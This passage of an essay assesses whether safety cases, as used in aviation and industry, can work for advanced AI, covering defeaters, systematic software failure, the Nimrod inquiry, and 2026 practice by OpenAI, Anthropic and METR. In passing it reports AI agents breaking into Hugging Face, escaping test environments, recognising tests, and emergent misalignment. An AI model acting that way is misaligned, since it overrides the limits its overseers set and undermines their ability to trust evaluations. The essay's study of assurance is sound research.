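| Staff would notice a bad update within a day | They noticed a planted one in three hours | They knew a drill was coming | Repeat the drill without warning |

The case also relies on an unwritten claim that these are all the hazards that matter. If someone can persuade the assistant to read out another customer's address, the assistant is unsafe even if all three claims are true, and more evidence for those claims wouldn't reveal the problem.

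Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters". In their method, Assurance 2.0, engineers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what engineers measured from the useful claim they want to draw from it. Here, the engineers measured 300 staff-written conversations, but the useful claim is about customers. Inferring one from the other is a problem of external validity, so a safety case is partly a list of findings applied to a new setting.

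### Random and systematic failures

Pumps wear out, and safety engineers call the resulting breakdowns random failures. A manufacturer that has tracked thousands of pumps can estimate how often one will break down, and a spare gives real protection because two pumps seldom break down at the same time.

Software doesn't wear out. With the day-30 fault, every copy of the refund program is wrong whenever a customer comes back on day 30, until somebody changes the code. Heidy Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety engineers therefore class software failures as systematic. The refund failures may look random in the shop's records, but only because customers arrive at random.

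Khlaaf objects to AI researchers borrowing methods from hardware safety. In failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, engineers go through a system's parts and ask how each could break and what would follow. No part of the refund program is broken in that sense, so the method would probably miss the program's fault. The method fits language models no better, because although a model's output is partly random, every copy has the same weights and hence the same tendency to go wrong.

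Since nobody can look up a failure rate for new software, industries regulate how people write it. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, has four integrity levels. If a hazard analysis shows that an emergency shutdown can fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, it needs level 3, and its programmers have to use stricter methods than at level 1. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

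These standards are based on the assumption that careful work leads to reliable programs. That is plausible, and aviation's record at step 7 supports it. But airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and cautious designers, so we can't tell from the record how much the standard contributed. Developers can also meet the 71 objectives without measuring a failure rate.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

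Aviation's record is even weaker evidence for safety cases, because regulators approve aircraft software mainly by checking it against the standard's objectives. The best-known evidence about safety cases themselves comes from one that failed.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered. It still listed about 40% of the hazards as "open" and another 30% as "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety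 case to a paperwork exercise.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 versions of one program, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She wants engineers to try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis. She also complained that publications on safety cases mostly explained how to write them or gave opinions instead of testing whether they worked.

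Her former co-author John Knight later looked for such tests. In a 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They grouped the results under seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each. Such a survey can show what practitioners value about safety cases, but it can't establish that projects with a safety case have fewer accidents than similar projects without one.

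Comparing accident rates between systems with and without safety cases would be very hard. If 1% of systems without safety cases had a serious accident and safety cases halved that rate, researchers would need to follow more than 9,000 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An easier experiment would be to delete a known hazard from some finished safety cases and count how many reviewers notice.

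The Nimrod case suggests that any benefit of a safety case comes from the search for hazards, not from the document. If so, a company that produced the document without the search would get no benefit. Nimrod doesn't prove that safety cases are useless, and Haddon-Cave recommended making them shorter and more practical, not abolishing them.

Bloomfield and Rushby also regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. Besides defeaters, they recommend separate "counter-cases", which argue that the system is unsafe. They also want engineers to ask whether each piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim equally well. For example, the 300 clean conversations would be just as likely if the assistant had trouble only with angry customers and staff had written no angry messages. These are sensible answers to Leveson, but again, nobody seems to have measured whether they work.

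### Where the steps break down

Bloomfield and Rushby expect problems with AI well before the final argument. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any system that relies on machine learning, because engineers don't understand it well enough to show that it meets a specification. Steps 1 to 5 are difficult for general-purpose models in particular, because their developers don't know where people will use them.

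They say assurance can go wrong in three ways. It can address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or leave its conclusions unexplained to the public. In 2024, they found that the company and government frameworks they had examined relied on weak methods such as red teaming. When these methods revealed a problem, the usual remedy was to adjust the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would instead have a simpler component outside the model check what it does, as the payment program does for the shop.

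A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby argued in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that the right method depends mostly on the ratio of conventional engineering to AI. A self-driving car has a lot of conventional engineering around its learned parts, so engineers can treat those parts as untrusted and check them from outside. With a logistics system built for one purpose, engineers can still identify hazards and work out how dependable the system has to be. When a product is little more than a wrapper around a language model, the checker will often have to be another AI system. At the far end of the range, general assistants do almost any task a person does at a computer, and it is hard even to specify a correct result, let alone check for one.

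Their advice is to concentrate on using AI safely and stop trying to build "safe AI". This works best when the model does little. It suits the shop's refunds, but an agent that spends a day on a research project makes thousands of choices that no simple guard could judge. A guard that is also a language model may share the agent's blind spots.

Bloomfield and Rushby also dismissed the existential dangers of AI as remote and a distraction from everyday harms. They are right that a small risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it, but their dismissal has held up poorly, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a year after the paper appeared. A hazard analysis for such agents now has to cover what they might do on their own initiative.

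### Models without an operating domain

Khlaaf's criticism begins at step 1. Developers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so evidence from motorway driving shows only how safe the car is on motorways. General-purpose models have no such domain, so nobody can say which hazards an assessment should include or whether a test resembled real use.

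Khlaaf also explains why process standards are much less useful for learned systems. These standards rely on programmers determining what a program does through its design and code, but the design of a learned system determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the training examples caused the bad behaviour, so a team could meet every objective for the training program and still get a model that suggests robbing a bank. Khlaaf would apply the same rigour to the history and documentation of the data. That should help with problems people can recognise in data, but reviewers might well have approved the examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences that also made a small model behave worse.

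Khlaaf's remedy is to assess a model separately for each use. Assessors go through a list of categories, such as the field of application, the people involved and the route by which harm could arise, and look for hazards where these interact. In one of her examples, a program that screens for skin cancer may miss cancers in patients who aren't white if its training data contain few pictures of darker skin. Assessors rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and rate it again. Aviation authorities similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than "vehicles" in general.

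The obvious objection is that companies sell general-purpose models because people can use them for anything. The same person may ask a chatbot about a holiday, a contract and a dose of medicine. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, and a single field such as health includes many uses. Some hazards also exist before anyone has chosen a use, as when an agent escapes from its test environment. Regulators partly agree with this objection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the EU's AI Act and a Californian law in covering risks from the models themselves.

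The two approaches can be combined. Aviation authorities certify engines as well as aircraft, and an engine's manufacturer states the limits within which its evidence holds. A model's developer could do the same for properties that matter in almost every use, such as how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. A hospital or shop using the model would then have to show that its own use stays within those limits. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something close to this when they ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to people building products with it. This division of work doesn't cover a customer who asks the developer's chatbot about medicine, because only the developer can assess that use.

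### Company practice in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI also keeps models contained during research and monitors them closely once staff use them. Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that companies only adjust the model is therefore partly out of date.

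Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case, though Anthropic doesn't call it one. The chapter on misalignment, which is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so the report at least states the claim that the shop's case left unstated. The chapter also lists doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

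Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four narrower claims support it, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and tests of their alignment. The conclusion of each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

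Several modest pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial chance of such misalignment is 10%, and that each of the four findings is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, together they cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all four would be equally misleading for the same reason, they count as one finding, and the chance falls only to about 3.6%. Test recognition could be such a reason, since the evidence about earlier models presumably also came partly from tests. Knight and Leveson found the same problem of shared weaknesses in separately written programs.

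Outside reviewers can look for shared weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic included a review by its own model Claude, but Claude may well miss the same problems the company does, so the reviews by METR are more valuable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

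For the chapter on AI that automates AI research, METR had much better access, including to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company has little reason to raise this kind of doubt about itself, so the finding is some evidence that outside review works.

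Readers can't check that doubt fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is better than publishing nothing, but the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR also can't refuse a developer a licence, as a nuclear regulator can.

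The evidence is also getting harder to produce. An easy way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it isn't capable of causing great harm. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

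### The Validity Case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a requirement for AI systems that influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job. An institution would have to write a "Validity Case" for each claim it relies on, stating what the claim means, what supports it, and why the evidence applies to the people and setting in question.

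In their main example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model has done well on past employees, and managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence. An assessor would reject that interpretation, because people also leave over bad working conditions. The assessor would also not approve automatic rejection, because the model's record covers only people the employer hired. It provides no evidence about the kinds of applicant the employer used to turn away. The same failure of positivity occurred when engineers relied on Ariane 4's flight record.

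Mukundan and colleagues use Pearl and Bareinboim's framework to explain what conclusions a trial can support. They also cite an experiment where Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some users left out important information, and some didn't follow good advice. A safety case based only on the models' own answers would have missed these problems because it wouldn't have covered how people used the models.

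Mukundan and colleagues use the framework only to set out what an institution must justify, and they don't draw a selection diagram for any of their examples. They acknowledge that they still need to test whether Validity Cases are effective, and warn that more documentation doesn't indicate success. Their proposal isn't designed for catastrophic risks, but a company could usefully ask the same question about every row of its safety case, namely what has to be the same in the test and in use for the evidence to count.

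### Verdict

Engineers can use the same form of argument for advanced AI, because they can state a claim about a language model, give their evidence and list their doubts without knowing how the model works inside. Whether doing this makes AI systems safer is unknown. It is also unknown for conventional systems, where nobody has measured the benefit well.

Much of the evidence used to argue that conventional software is safe does not carry over to AI models. Following a process standard is weak evidence of how a model will behave, because its behaviour depends on what it learned from its data. Process standards still apply unchanged to the training program and to the software around the model. Test results and proofs have the same limits here as elsewhere.

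Hazard analysis carries over after redesign if a company restricts the model to a stated use and puts checks around it. For an assistant that anyone may ask about anything, engineers can analyse the hazards they think of, but without a defined range of uses they can't argue that their list is complete.
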